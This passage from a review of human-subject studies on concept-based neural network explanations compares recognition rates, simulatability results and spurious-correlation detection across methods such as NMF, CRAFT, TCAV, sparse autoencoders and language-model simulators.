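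Neither study included ICE. In 2020, ICE with NMF reached 74.4% on the same type of network, slightly more than HU-MCD or ConEx did later. The classes, the number of example pictures and the answer options all differed, so these scores don't establish whether the newer methods are better or worse than ICE.

Part of the gain may also come from how the methods display their concepts. MCD shows blocky heatmaps, while HU-MCD shows neat outlines produced by a model that learned from outlines people had checked or drawn. A cleanly cut-out tail is easy to match with other tails. But HU-MCD still groups segments by the classifier's activations, so the display can't explain the whole gain. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show MCD's concepts with the same outlines.

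### Single channels against learned directions

All of these methods assume that people recognise learned directions more easily than the network's own channels. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested this directly in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024; final journal version 2026), the largest of these studies. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed the attention checks and met the other requirements.

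A participant saw nine pictures with high scores on the right of the screen, nine with very low scores on the left, and two new pictures in the middle. They had to choose the new picture that belonged with those on the right, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one group the scores came from single channels, which Colin and colleagues call neurons, and for the other from concepts that CRAFT had learned with NMF. Each participant did this for 40 different channels or concepts, out of 80 per network.

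In the first experiment, participants could choose correctly by recognising the category of object rather than the concept, a flaw that Colin and colleagues also identify in earlier studies of this kind. For example, if a channel responds to fish scales, the pictures on the right are mostly fish and those on the left might be dogs, so a participant can pick the new fish without noticing the scales. The second and third experiments therefore used low-scoring pictures from the same or closely related categories as the high-scoring ones.

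| Experiment | Single channels | NMF concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| 2. ResNet50, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| 3. VGG16, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People scored higher with the concepts than with single channels in every comparison, and on ResNet50 the gap nearly doubled when the categories were similar. If we assume that people either recognise the pattern or guess, the score of 85.1% with concepts means that they recognised it in 70% of the trials, and the 76.2% with single channels means 52%. So people can often recognise single channels too, at least one at a time. Colin and colleagues inspected the trials and acknowledge that the control worked only in part, so some people may still have answered from the category alone.

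They also checked whether the concepts affected the network's output, measuring influence as slope times score. Concepts and channels had about the same influence in ResNet50, and concepts had slightly more in VGG16. The concepts' advantage grew towards the later layers, which is convenient because the weighted sum is exact only at the last layer.

However, the experiment started from channels. For each channel, Colin and colleagues took the 300 pictures that activated it most, learned ten concepts from the layer's activations on those pictures, and kept the concept that was most often the strongest. This matches each channel with a concept for a fair comparison, but ICE and CRAFT normally find concepts for a class differently, so the percentages may not carry over to their explanations.

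Similarly, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image network, principal components were easier for people to understand than single neurons and described the network more completely. This is consistent with PCA's bad result in ICE's experiment, because PCA can be better than single channels and still be much worse than NMF.

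### Only the strongest examples

Nearly all of these scores come from pictures that activate a concept strongly. Zhang and colleagues took their test pictures from the 10% that scored highest for the concept, and illustrated each candidate with its five best examples. The studies of HU-MCD and ConEx used the ten best. Colin and colleagues drew the high-scoring pictures for each channel from its top 150 of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set.

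Zhang and colleagues had a good reason for this choice, since it would be unfair to expect people to find the "tail" concept in a photograph that shows only the front half of a dog. But a local linear explanation has to account for whatever photograph the user has, and many of its concepts will have middling scores.

Suppose images of zebra stripes score 9 or 10 on a learned direction, and images of wire fences score about 4. The top examples all show stripes, people match them perfectly, and everyone names the concept "stripes". Then a photograph of a horse behind a fence scores 4, and with a weight of 2.5, "stripes" is listed in the explanation as contributing 10 to the logit. The name is wrong for this picture even though the contribution is calculated correctly, and none of the matching tests would have revealed the error.

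Oikarinen and Weng (2024) make the same criticism of most methods for describing neurons, and show that explaining only a neuron's highest activations is not enough. The percentages in this section are therefore best read as upper limits on how often people would recognise a concept in an ordinary photograph. The ranking of the methods could also change if some produce directions that stay coherent at lower scores. A study could check this by drawing test pictures from the whole range of scores.

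### Sparse autoencoders

None of the studies above tested a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Colin and colleagues avoided SAEs because the directions SAEs learn can contain negative numbers, which don't occur after a ReLU, and because the results depend heavily on the training settings. Each SAE has thousands of concepts, and testing them all on people would be expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes for human tests.

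Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, replace the participants with language models. One model writes a caption for every patch of a picture. Another receives the captions and patch scores from five pictures that activate a concept strongly, and describes the concept. A simulator then receives this description and the captions of ten more pictures, five with high activations and five chosen at random, and predicts the score of every patch. The concept's grade is the correlation between predicted and real scores. The random pictures make this somewhat stricter than the tests with top examples, because the simulator must also predict where the concept is absent.

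Chiaburu and colleagues validated the grade in a user study, then compared it with the usual measures for vision SAEs, such as how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations and how few concepts are active at once. These measures did not correlate with the grade or with one another. An SAE that scores well on the usual measures may therefore have concepts that people can't make sense of.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compare SAE concepts with labels that people have already attached to pictures. They treat each concept as either on or off, and look for the small group of concepts that together best match a label such as "striped belly". They need a group because an SAE may split this attribute into one concept for stripes and another for bellies.

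A concept matched to "striped" could still be responding to something else, such as branches, if birds with striped bellies usually sit on them. Klotz and colleagues therefore generated pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute. When a bird's belly changes from solid to striped, the concepts matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off.

Of the measures Klotz and colleagues tried, only their matching score and this switching test reliably distinguished trained SAEs from SAEs with random weights. Larger SAEs matched the labels better but tended to respond less correctly to the changes, so they recommend a moderate size. Their approach misses concepts that people would recognise at once but that nobody labelled.

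### The most faithful concepts are not the most recognisable

Three of the studies also ranked their methods by faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues did this by rebuilding the activations, and the other two by deleting and inserting concepts.

| Study | Matching by people, best first | Faithfulness, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | NMF, clustering, PCA | PCA, NMF, clustering |
| Grobrügge and colleagues | HU-MCD, ACE, MCD | HU-MCD, MCD, ACE |
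| Elisha and colleagues | ConEx, ACE, MCD | ConEx, MCD, ACE |

An engineer who chose a method by faithfulness alone in 2020 would have picked PCA, which ranked first on faithfulness but last on how well people matched its concepts. ACE and MCD also swapped places between the two rankings in both later studies.

One possible reason is that PCA and MCD cover a lot of the activations with few concepts, but neither is optimised to make those concepts look different from each other.

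HU-MCD and ConEx came first on both counts, so a method can do well on both. But each time, the people who ran the tests had also invented the winning method. None of these matching tests included the SAE, the most faithful method in most of Kumar and Ahuja's comparisons.

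## Do weighted concepts help people predict the model?

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answers. Researchers call this simulatability, and they test it by giving people explanations and asking them to predict the model's outputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the surrogate is a person or a language model. In SURF, the surrogate is a program that adds up the weighted scores. People in the recognition tests never had to predict the model's answer from an explanation.

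Testing whether a local linear explanation helps people predict the model is awkward because the explanation practically contains the answer. A reader who sees contributions of 5.0 for "zebra" and 1.2 for "horse" can predict "zebra" without understanding anything. Experimenters have dealt with this by having participants fill in the concept scores themselves, or by removing the explanation before the test.

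### Adding up the concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues had participants work out the scores themselves. They explained a scene classifier with the same regression on concept labels that they had used to compare probe datasets, which gives each scene a list of concept weights and a constant. In their example, the weights for "golf course" include 2.61 for grass, 1.85 for sky and −1.94 for a building, and the constant is 3.71. A photograph with grass and sky but none of the other listed concepts therefore scores 2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17 for "golf course".

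The study had 125 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, in four groups. Three groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They looked at a photograph and ticked the concepts they could see. The web page then added up the weights for four candidate scenes, labelled only A, B, C and D, and the participants chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. The fourth group got no concepts and instead saw, for each scene, ten photographs that the model had assigned to it.

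| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Concepts recognised, of those present | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

All four groups did far better than the 25% expected from guessing, but the concepts gave little or no advantage over the examples and took longer to use. The group shown 8 concepts scored 4.8 points higher than the group shown examples, with a standard error of nearly 8 points. The error is large because each of these groups had 25 people and accuracy varied a lot within them, with standard deviations of 24 to 30 points. The true difference could be zero, but it could also be 15 points in favour of the concepts.

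For the concept groups, the first row of the table scores predictions that Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated from the concepts each person ticked, not the scenes people chose themselves. The prediction was the scene with the highest sum. The study used only photographs for which the true concept labels led to the model's answer, so anyone who ticked every concept correctly was certain to score 100%, and every wrong prediction came from ticking concepts incorrectly.

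One mistake in ticking concepts can change the prediction. On the practice page, ticking "wall" and "person" gives Scene 3 a sum of 6.46 and Scene 1 a sum of 4.81. The weight for "floor" is −2.24 in Scene 3 and 1.63 in Scene 1. If the participant also ticks "floor", Scene 3 drops to 4.22 and Scene 1 rises to 6.44, so the prediction changes from Scene 3 to Scene 1.

So the experiment mainly measured how well people detect concepts in photographs, and how much their errors affect the result when a computer does the arithmetic. It is weaker evidence of whether they understood the model, since a participant could tick the boxes and pick the largest sum without looking at a single weight. The people who saw examples had no computed sums and had to judge for themselves which scene fitted best.

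The choice of photographs also favoured the concepts. In ordinary use, some sums would point to the wrong class even if participants ticked every concept correctly, because the regression doesn't always match the model's prediction. The concepts were also everyday words from a labelled dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues say they were evaluating linear combinations of concepts as a form of explanation, not any particular method. With directions learned by NMF, participants would first have to work out what each concept was from a few crops, which would probably make the ticking even harder.

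However, a program that explains a single photograph supplies the scores, so its readers would not make these detection errors. They would need to spot concepts themselves only when predicting the model's answer to a new photograph. Making such predictions is arguably the purpose of understanding a model, but it is harder than reading an explanation.

### Where the limit of 32 comes from

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, a number they describe as an upper bound on what people can handle. This recommendation would rule out a good deal of existing practice, including Zhou and colleagues' method for splitting a class's weights, which draws on 660 concepts, and Koh and colleagues' bird model, which uses 112.

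After the prediction task, participants also chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation. They first saw bar charts showing that longer explanations led to the model's answer more often. In total, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts (28%, 33% and 21%, respectively), and only 6% preferred 64. Some participants wrote that fewer was simply better, while others had weighed how much each increase in length would improve correctness.

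Going from 8 to 32 concepts also nearly tripled the time participants spent on each photograph and lowered the share of concepts they recognised by 15 percentage points. Participants given 32 concepts saw five photographs each instead of ten, because the full set was too long and overwhelming.

Prediction accuracy, however, hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and no participants did the task with 64, so the study did not find a number of concepts at which people stop being able to predict the model. Accuracy may have held steady partly because the extra concepts have small weights. In one 32-concept explanation, the weights for a single scene run from −2.73 for a skyscraper down to 0.07 for a mountain, and overlooking the mountain would rarely change the answer. Longer lists also contain more things that are easy to miss, such as an ashcan or an awning, which would help explain why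 recognition fell.

So the figure of 32 is better read as a limit on people's patience than on their understanding. It also comes from a task in which people had to make a decision about every concept. In a more recent experiment, *Clarity* (2026) showed people a list of a concept bottleneck model's active concepts, coloured green if they supported the model's answer and red if they opposed it, and asked whether the answer was right. It capped the list at 70 concepts to avoid overwhelming people. Reading a coloured list is less work than ticking one, so a higher cap may be reasonable. But some models still produced a mixture of supporting and opposing concepts that made the answer look arbitrary.

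Experts seem to have difficulty too. Schrouff and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers and practitioners whether a model would predict "zebra" for particular images. Participants without explanations were right 69% of the time, and those with global explanations, which gave the importance of each concept to the class as a whole, were right 65% of the time. The drop was barely significant (p = 0.03, before any correction for multiple tests), so it is weak evidence of harm, but there was no sign of a benefit. Participants may have already assumed what the global explanations showed, that stripes matter for zebras, and so become no better at spotting the zebras the model would miss.

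### Taking the explanation away

In the study of text classifiers by Sun and colleagues, participants could see the contributions and often read the answer from them. Another weakness is that the texts were chosen so the classifiers would label 80% to 90% of them correctly. A participant who ignored the model and judged every text correctly would therefore have matched it about that often.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) designed a test that avoids the first problem throughout and the second in most of its tasks. A participant sees five training pictures, each with the model's prediction and an explanation. The explanations then disappear, and the participant predicts the model's answers for seven new pictures. The cycle runs three times, for 15 training pictures and 21 test pictures in all. Participants can look back at the training examples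 during the test, so they don't have to rely on memory, and they never see the true labels.

Each person works with only one kind of explanation. One group gets none. A control group gets a heatmap that is computed from the picture alone, without the model, in case any extra image makes people pay more attention. The result for an explanation method is its Utility:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P(\text{people trained with explanations predict the model correctly})}{P(\text{people trained without explanations predict the model correctly})}$$

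If the first group is right 75% of the time and the second 60%, the Utility is 1.25. A value below 1 means people did better without the explanations.

Colin and colleagues used three tasks, each with two classes. In the first, a network distinguishes huskies from wolves but relies on the background, such as snow or grass. It misclassified half of the pictures shown, so a participant who judged by the animal would score only 50%. In the second, a network sorts leaves into two plant families with similar shapes, and laypeople have to discover what it relies on. In the third, an ordinary ResNet50 distinguishes kit foxes from red foxes, and half of its answers were also wrong.

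They tested six saliency methods, with about 30 people per method and task. Fel and colleagues later ran the same test on ACE and two versions of CRAFT. One version of CRAFT showed people only the global concepts, and the other also showed a heatmap for each training picture that marked where each concept appeared. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged here over the three sessions, for these concept methods and for the saliency methods that did best on the huskies and the leaves.

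| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

The result for huskies and wolves is the best evidence so far that concepts help people predict a model. With the full version of CRAFT, people were right 90.6% of the time after five training pictures. Their average accuracy over the three sessions was 12 points higher than with Grad-CAM, and CRAFT's Utility was 94.5 / 61.6 = 1.53. But the task suits concepts unusually well, because the network's rule fits into a short sentence about the background and a participant can learn nearly all of it from a few crops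 of snow.

On the leaves task, CRAFT beat SmoothGrad by about one percentage point, or a quarter of an answer per person, which is too small a difference to tell the two apart. ACE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three tasks, so presenting an explanation as concepts is evidently not enough to make it more useful than a saliency map.

Fel and colleagues also did not randomly assign people to CRAFT and the older methods. Their figures for the saliency methods and for no explanation are identical to those of Colin and colleagues, which means they compared their own participants with people from the earlier study. The protocol allows such comparisons because each group sees only one condition. Still, the pool of people on a crowdsourcing site can change over time, which is another reason not to treat a one-point gap as meaningful. Such a change is very unlikely to explain the whole gap on the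 huskies.

Comparing the two versions of CRAFT gives a rare measurement of how much a local explanation adds to a global one. Adding heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 points on the huskies, by less than 2 on the leaves and not at all on the foxes. The heatmaps show where a concept is but not how much it contributed to the prediction. CRAFT's success therefore supports combining concepts with locations, but doesn't test whether the weighted sum helps.

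### The foxes

No explanation helped on the foxes. All three groups given concept explanations scored below the group given none, and the ACE group scored below the 50% expected from guessing. With the full version of CRAFT, accuracy fell from 56.5% in the first session to 49.4% in the last, so more training did not help. People may have drawn wrong rules from what they saw.

Before CRAFT, Colin and colleagues had suggested that saliency maps fail here because they show only location. To check this, they compared the highlighted regions of the two classes using a metric that approximates human judgements of visual similarity. Saliency maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike.

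CRAFT was meant to show what the network detects in those regions, but people did no better with it. Perhaps crops of a kit fox's ear and a red fox's ear look much the same to laypeople, who then can't tell which feature of the ear the concept stands for. Or the explanations may not have suited the task. Participants had to predict which of two similar classes the network would choose, and a concept such as the coat shared by beagles and foxhounds can support both. The contrastive explanations of Visser and colleagues address that choice directly, so the foxes would be a natural test for them.

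The fox results also show that testing on a single easy task can mislead. Testing CRAFT only on the huskies would have suggested that people can learn to predict a network almost perfectly from its concepts.

Colin and colleagues looked for a measure that could replace tests with people, but found that faithfulness was a poor substitute. They scored each saliency method with a deletion test and compared the result with its Utility. The relation was weak and, if anything, negative, and some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. The comparison covers six saliency methods and no concept methods, but it fits the recognition studies, where PCA was the most faithful method and the hardest for people to use.

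Other experiments suggest modest gains. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), saliency maps significantly improved people's predictions of a classifier's outcome, but people who saw the maps were still right only 60.7% of the time. *Why do These Match?* (2019) had people guess which of two pairs of images a model considered more similar. Naming an attribute that the images shared improved accuracy by 3% to 7.5% over saliency maps alone. This is some support for words over heatmaps, although the model measured similarity rather than classifying images.

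### Language models as participants

The study by Ramaswamy and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation and cost about $800. Testing many concept methods on several models would take thousands of participants. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the people with language models, which they call simulators. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o-mini. They covered 24,560 combinations of settings and cost about $7.

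The models to be predicted are text classifiers that sort short biographies by occupation, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. ConSim closely follows the protocol of Colin and colleagues. First, the simulator reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a global explanation that lists the important concepts for each class. In a learning phase, it reads 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and, in some versions, a local explanation of each prediction. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's answers for 20 new texts without explanations of those answers. Half of all the texts are ones the classifier got wrong.

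The local explanations are simplified weighted sums. Poché and colleagues learned the concepts from the layer before the output and multiplied each concept's score by its slope, which gives the concept's exact contribution when the last layer is linear. They left out small contributions and replaced the others with one of four symbols, from two minus signs to two plus signs, because the simulators did better with symbols than with numbers. Each concept was shown as the five words that activated it most, such as "surgery", "operation" and "procedure".

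They compared NMF and sparse autoencoders with three other ways of finding directions: PCA, singular value decomposition (a close relative of PCA) and independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent. In another condition, they used the network's individual units as concepts.

| Concepts | Average gain over no explanation, in percentage points |
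|---|---|
| NMF | 7.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 3.9 |
| Independent component analysis | 3.5 |
| Single units | 2.1 |
| PCA | −1.8 |
| Singular value decomposition | −2.8 |

NMF came first overall, and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 also ranked it first. The averages are not quite comparable, because NMF works only on classifiers with non-negative activations. In the settings where both could run, NMF beat single units by only 1.0 point. The gains also varied widely between settings, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points for NMF.

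NMF and PCA come in the same order in the matching test of Zhang and colleagues, where people recognised NMF's concepts much more often. This agreement is reassuring, although one test used pictures and the other text, and only one involved predicting a model. ConSim's scores also rose with faithfulness and fell as more concepts were active at once. This differs from what Colin and colleagues found when people used saliency maps, so the properties of an explanation that help a simulator may not be the ones that help a person.

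The gains depended heavily on whether the simulator knew the names of the classes. With the real names, such as "surgeon" and "nurse", adding explanations changed the average score by between −0.5 and 1.7 points. Poché and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts, so they also ran every test with the names replaced by labels such as "Class_0". With these labels, explanations added between 4.4 and 15.0 points.

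Once the simulator had a global list of concepts for each class, adding local explanations, which gave the concepts' contributions for each learning text, lowered the average score by 0.2 points with real names and by 1.6 points with anonymous ones. This is the most discouraging result in ConSim for local linear explanations. It may be partly due to the format, since four symbols leave out most of the information in a weighted sum.

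### Right answers without the explanation

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), with new classifiers and four other simulators: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. They broadly reproduced the ranking. Sparse autoencoders, independent component analysis and Semi-NMF (used because the new classifiers had negative activations) did better than no explanation, and PCA and singular value decomposition stayed near the bottom. They then examined how the simulators reached their answers.

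With the real class names, concepts generally improved the scores of three simulators by one to three points and lowered Llama's. Word saliency scores and written justifications did no better. Even without explanations, the simulators matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets, given only a description of the task and the class names. Since the classifier was wrong on half the texts, a simulator that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, a simulator must also have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts were hard for both.

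The problem is clearest in the IMDB film reviews. Given only the class names, every simulator gave the review's true label more than 90% of the time but agreed with the classifier on only about half of the reviews. Anyone who labelled the reviews correctly and ignored the classifier's mistakes would agree with it about as often. Explicitly telling simulators to imitate another classifier, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered the scores.

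The quality of the concepts made surprisingly little difference. For the class "dentist", the sparse autoencoder produced a concept with the words "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while singular value decomposition produced one with "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", which counted against the class. A person would find the first far more helpful, yet both methods had an average score of 0.712 when the task was to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. Explanations helped most on texts whose emotions are hard to separate, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did less well without them.

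Anonymous labels remove this shortcut but create another. Poché and colleagues showed this with an explanation that uses the class names as concepts. It explains the prediction "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon", which doesn't show how the classifier works. This explanation was no better than none when the labels were real class names, but with anonymous labels it beat every other concept method, and it beat no explanation by 13.8 points. It helped because it revealed that "Class_0" meant "surgeon". Hiding the class names inside the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, since a concept described as "scalpel" and "operation" reveals the class just as well.

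This casts doubt on the larger gains in ConSim. The largest, 15.0 points, came from prompts with anonymous labels and no learning texts, where a simulator without explanations cannot tell what each label means. Much of that gain probably came from using the explanations to work out what the labels meant. Ramaswamy and colleagues also hid the names of their scenes, but working out those names could not raise the reported accuracy, because they calculated it from the concepts participants ticked.

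People can also take the first shortcut. Participants who know what a positive review looks like will match a good classifier's predictions without reading an explanation, as they did in the study by Sun and colleagues. But fatigue doesn't affect a simulator that processes 20 texts and a long list of concepts, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues had to halve the task for participants who worked with 32 concepts. ConSim also gives its simulators every concept as a list of words, while those participants had to find the concepts in photographs, which is where they made their mistakes.

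If an explanation raises a simulator's score by more than the class names alone would, the gain can therefore show that the explanation contains information some reader could use, but not that people would find and use it. The lack of a gain is even harder to interpret, because a simulator that can solve the task directly may not use a good explanation. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models and people reached similar results, but acknowledge that there is no proof that people would rank the concept methods in the same order.

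The simulators in the replication were also small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and they answered without a reasoning step. Larger models might follow the explanations more closely, but they would also be better at the classification task, so they might be just as likely to ignore the explanations. Measuring how well simulators' results predict people's would require an experiment that gives both groups the same explanations and test items.

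Until then, simulators are probably most useful for checking a test before people take it. If a language model can predict the classifier's output on 70% of the items from the class names alone, many participants could too, and the researchers should look for harder items. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors for this reason. They also recommend adding an explanation that only reveals the labels, as a baseline for the real explanations.

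## Can people tell from concepts what a model relies on?

People can predict a model's answers without knowing what it relies on, for example by classifying the pictures correctly themselves. Some experiments therefore ask participants more directly which features the model uses. To know the right answer, experimenters plant a feature in the training pictures or measure how strongly each feature affects the model's answers.

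In the best-known experiment of this kind, from the paper that introduced TCAV, Kim and colleagues wrote a caption at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each on pictures with a different share of wrong captions. When every caption is right, a network can classify a picture by the object, the caption or both. To find out which each network used, the researchers tested it on pictures without captions, where a network that depends on the caption should do badly. All four networks recognised cabs mainly by the object, but what they used to recognise cucumbers varied.

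Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at saliency maps for two of the networks. Each person saw two kinds of map for one network and rated how important the object and the caption were to that network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when chance was 50%. They were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The two kinds of map never both led people to the right answer.

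This result counts against saliency maps, but it doesn't measure how well people use concepts, because Kim and colleagues don't report showing TCAV scores to any participants. They calculated the scores themselves and compared them with the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions. The two agreed closely, which supports the claim that the scores are faithful but doesn't show that they help people understand a model better.

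A later review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), says that participants were "almost always" right when they had TCAV scores. It attributes this result to the original paper, which reports no such condition. Been Kim is an author of both, so the claim may rest on unpublished data, or it may be a mistake. It shouldn't count as evidence unless supporting data are published.

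The missing condition would also have been an easy test, because participants could have read the answer almost directly from a chart with a high bar for "cab" and a low bar for "caption". The hard part is thinking to check the caption, and the experimenters had already done that for them.

### Knowing what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Been Kim, showed people TCAV scores and varied whether participants knew which spurious correlation to suspect (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022).

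The researchers first tested the method without participants, on networks that estimate a child's stage of development from an x-ray of the hand. They added a hospital tag to every training picture in one class, "pre-puberty". In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background instead. A network counted as relying on the tag if adding it to pictures from other classes changed the network's answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

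When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, TCAV detected the first two but had trouble with the blur. When they tested only concepts a radiologist would think of, such as the wrist, a statistical test found no difference between the scores of a flawed network and a sound one. An analyst who didn't think to test for the tag would therefore have had no warning. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than saliency maps, which often highlighted the tag even in networks that didn't rely on it.

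In the study with people, 200 participants assessed a classifier of dog breeds, and about half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These were the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
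|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rated the flawed model below the scale's midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that concept scores help a user tell that a model relies on a visible signal the user already suspects, and that no method they tested works reliably without that suspicion.

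It's less clear that the warning helped people who saw TCAV scores tell the two models apart. In the table, their median for the flawed model was one point lower than for the sound model with or without the warning. The warning seems to have made them judge both models more harshly. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

With discovery methods, people might not need to suspect the tag beforehand, because nobody has to name it in advance. Adebayo and colleagues expect ACE to find a tag, since a segmentation program can cut it out of the picture, but they don't expect it to find a blur. Even if ACE discovers a concept, people might not recognise what it means for the model.

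### Peeky and Stretchy

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) put that question to people who had no prior suspicion about what the model relied on. They invented two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, so that nobody would have prior knowledge of them. Each animal has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs sits further inwards on a Peeky and further outwards on a Stretchy.

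Some animals have legs in between those of a typical Peeky and a typical Stretchy, so the legs don't show which class they belong to. Among these animals, Stretchies are more likely to be red and Peekies blue, so a network can gain accuracy by using colour. Block shape is a subtler bias. Clear Peekies have mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones, but shape doesn't help classify the ambiguous animals. Background colour and posture are unrelated to the class.

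A network may not learn a bias that is present in the pictures, so Sixt and colleagues measured what theirs had learned. They generated pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute and compared the network's outputs. Changing the legs reversed the network's prediction 41.7% of the time, changing the colour 7.1% and changing the shape 3.9%. Changes in background and posture also reversed some predictions, but they did not shift the logit in a consistent direction. The correct answers were therefore that legs, colour and shape are relevant, and background and posture are not.

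In a preliminary study, people looked at a plain grid of pictures sorted by the network's output. Only 49% noticed that colour mattered, so an explanation could still improve on the grid. Sixt and colleagues then registered their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance and recruited 240 people with academic degrees for the main study. Participants watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding, leaving 192.

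Each participant saw one of three displays, each with 50 pictures. The first was the plain grid, with columns running from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". The second showed counterfactual images, in which an animal changes step by step so that the network's answer moves from one class to the other. Sixt and colleagues could produce these images exactly, because their network is invertible, meaning its internal features can be turned back into a picture. The third showed concepts from an adapted version of ICE, each illustrated by example pictures with the relevant regions highlighted. Participants then marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system.

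| Attribute | Correct answer | Plain grid | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of legs | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour of animal | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape of blocks | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

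Random guessing would score 50%, and marking every attribute as relevant would score 60%. The concept group scored lower than both, so they had evidently drawn wrong conclusions from the display. About 81% of them thought the background was relevant, but only 46% thought the legs were, even though the legs mattered most.

Participants did not do significantly better overall with the counterfactual images than with the grid. The images helped them judge legs and colour but made them worse at judging the background, which changed slightly in the images as a side effect. Twelve participants took this change as a sign that the background mattered.

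Sixt and colleagues had predicted that the concept group would do worse than the grid group. Colour, block shape and posture all occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the animal can't show which of them the network uses. Leg position is also hard to highlight because it is a relation between the legs and the spine. One participant expected a relevant leg position to produce a highlight on the legs and the nearest part of the spine. The highlights covered at least the whole animal, so this person saw no sign that the legs mattered. The high error on the background may have a similar cause. The concept scores came from a coarse 8-by-8 grid, and a highlight that spills over the animal's edge makes it seem that the network uses the background.

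### How fair was the test?

The concepts in this study were poor. ICE normally uses NMF, but the layer that Sixt and colleagues chose has negative activations, so they dropped the non-negativity constraint altogether instead of switching to Semi-NMF. This makes the method more like principal component analysis, whose concepts people found much harder to match.

The concepts were also only weakly related to the network's output. Sixt and colleagues computed ten concepts and kept the five that correlated most strongly with the logit. Those correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.34, so even the best concept accounted for less than 12% (0.34²) of the variation in the logit. When only the legs changed, their position accounted for 93% of the variation in the network's response, so a concept that tracked the legs closely should have correlated far more strongly. Participants could therefore have interpreted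 every concept perfectly without finding out what the network relied on.

This makes the result weak evidence against concepts in general. It shows what happens when people get unfaithful concepts without a measure of how unfaithful they are. That could easily happen in practice, but an analyst who saw correlations this low would have reason not to show the concepts to anyone.

The comparison also gave the other displays an advantage. The grid and the counterfactual images were arranged by the network's output, so people could see what changed between one class and the other. The concept display did not link its pictures to either class. Sixt and colleagues feared that such a link would confuse people because the correlations were so weak. They argue that the arrangement was fair because participants judged relevance to the system as a whole. Still, part of the gap may be due to people seeing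 the network's output in the other displays.

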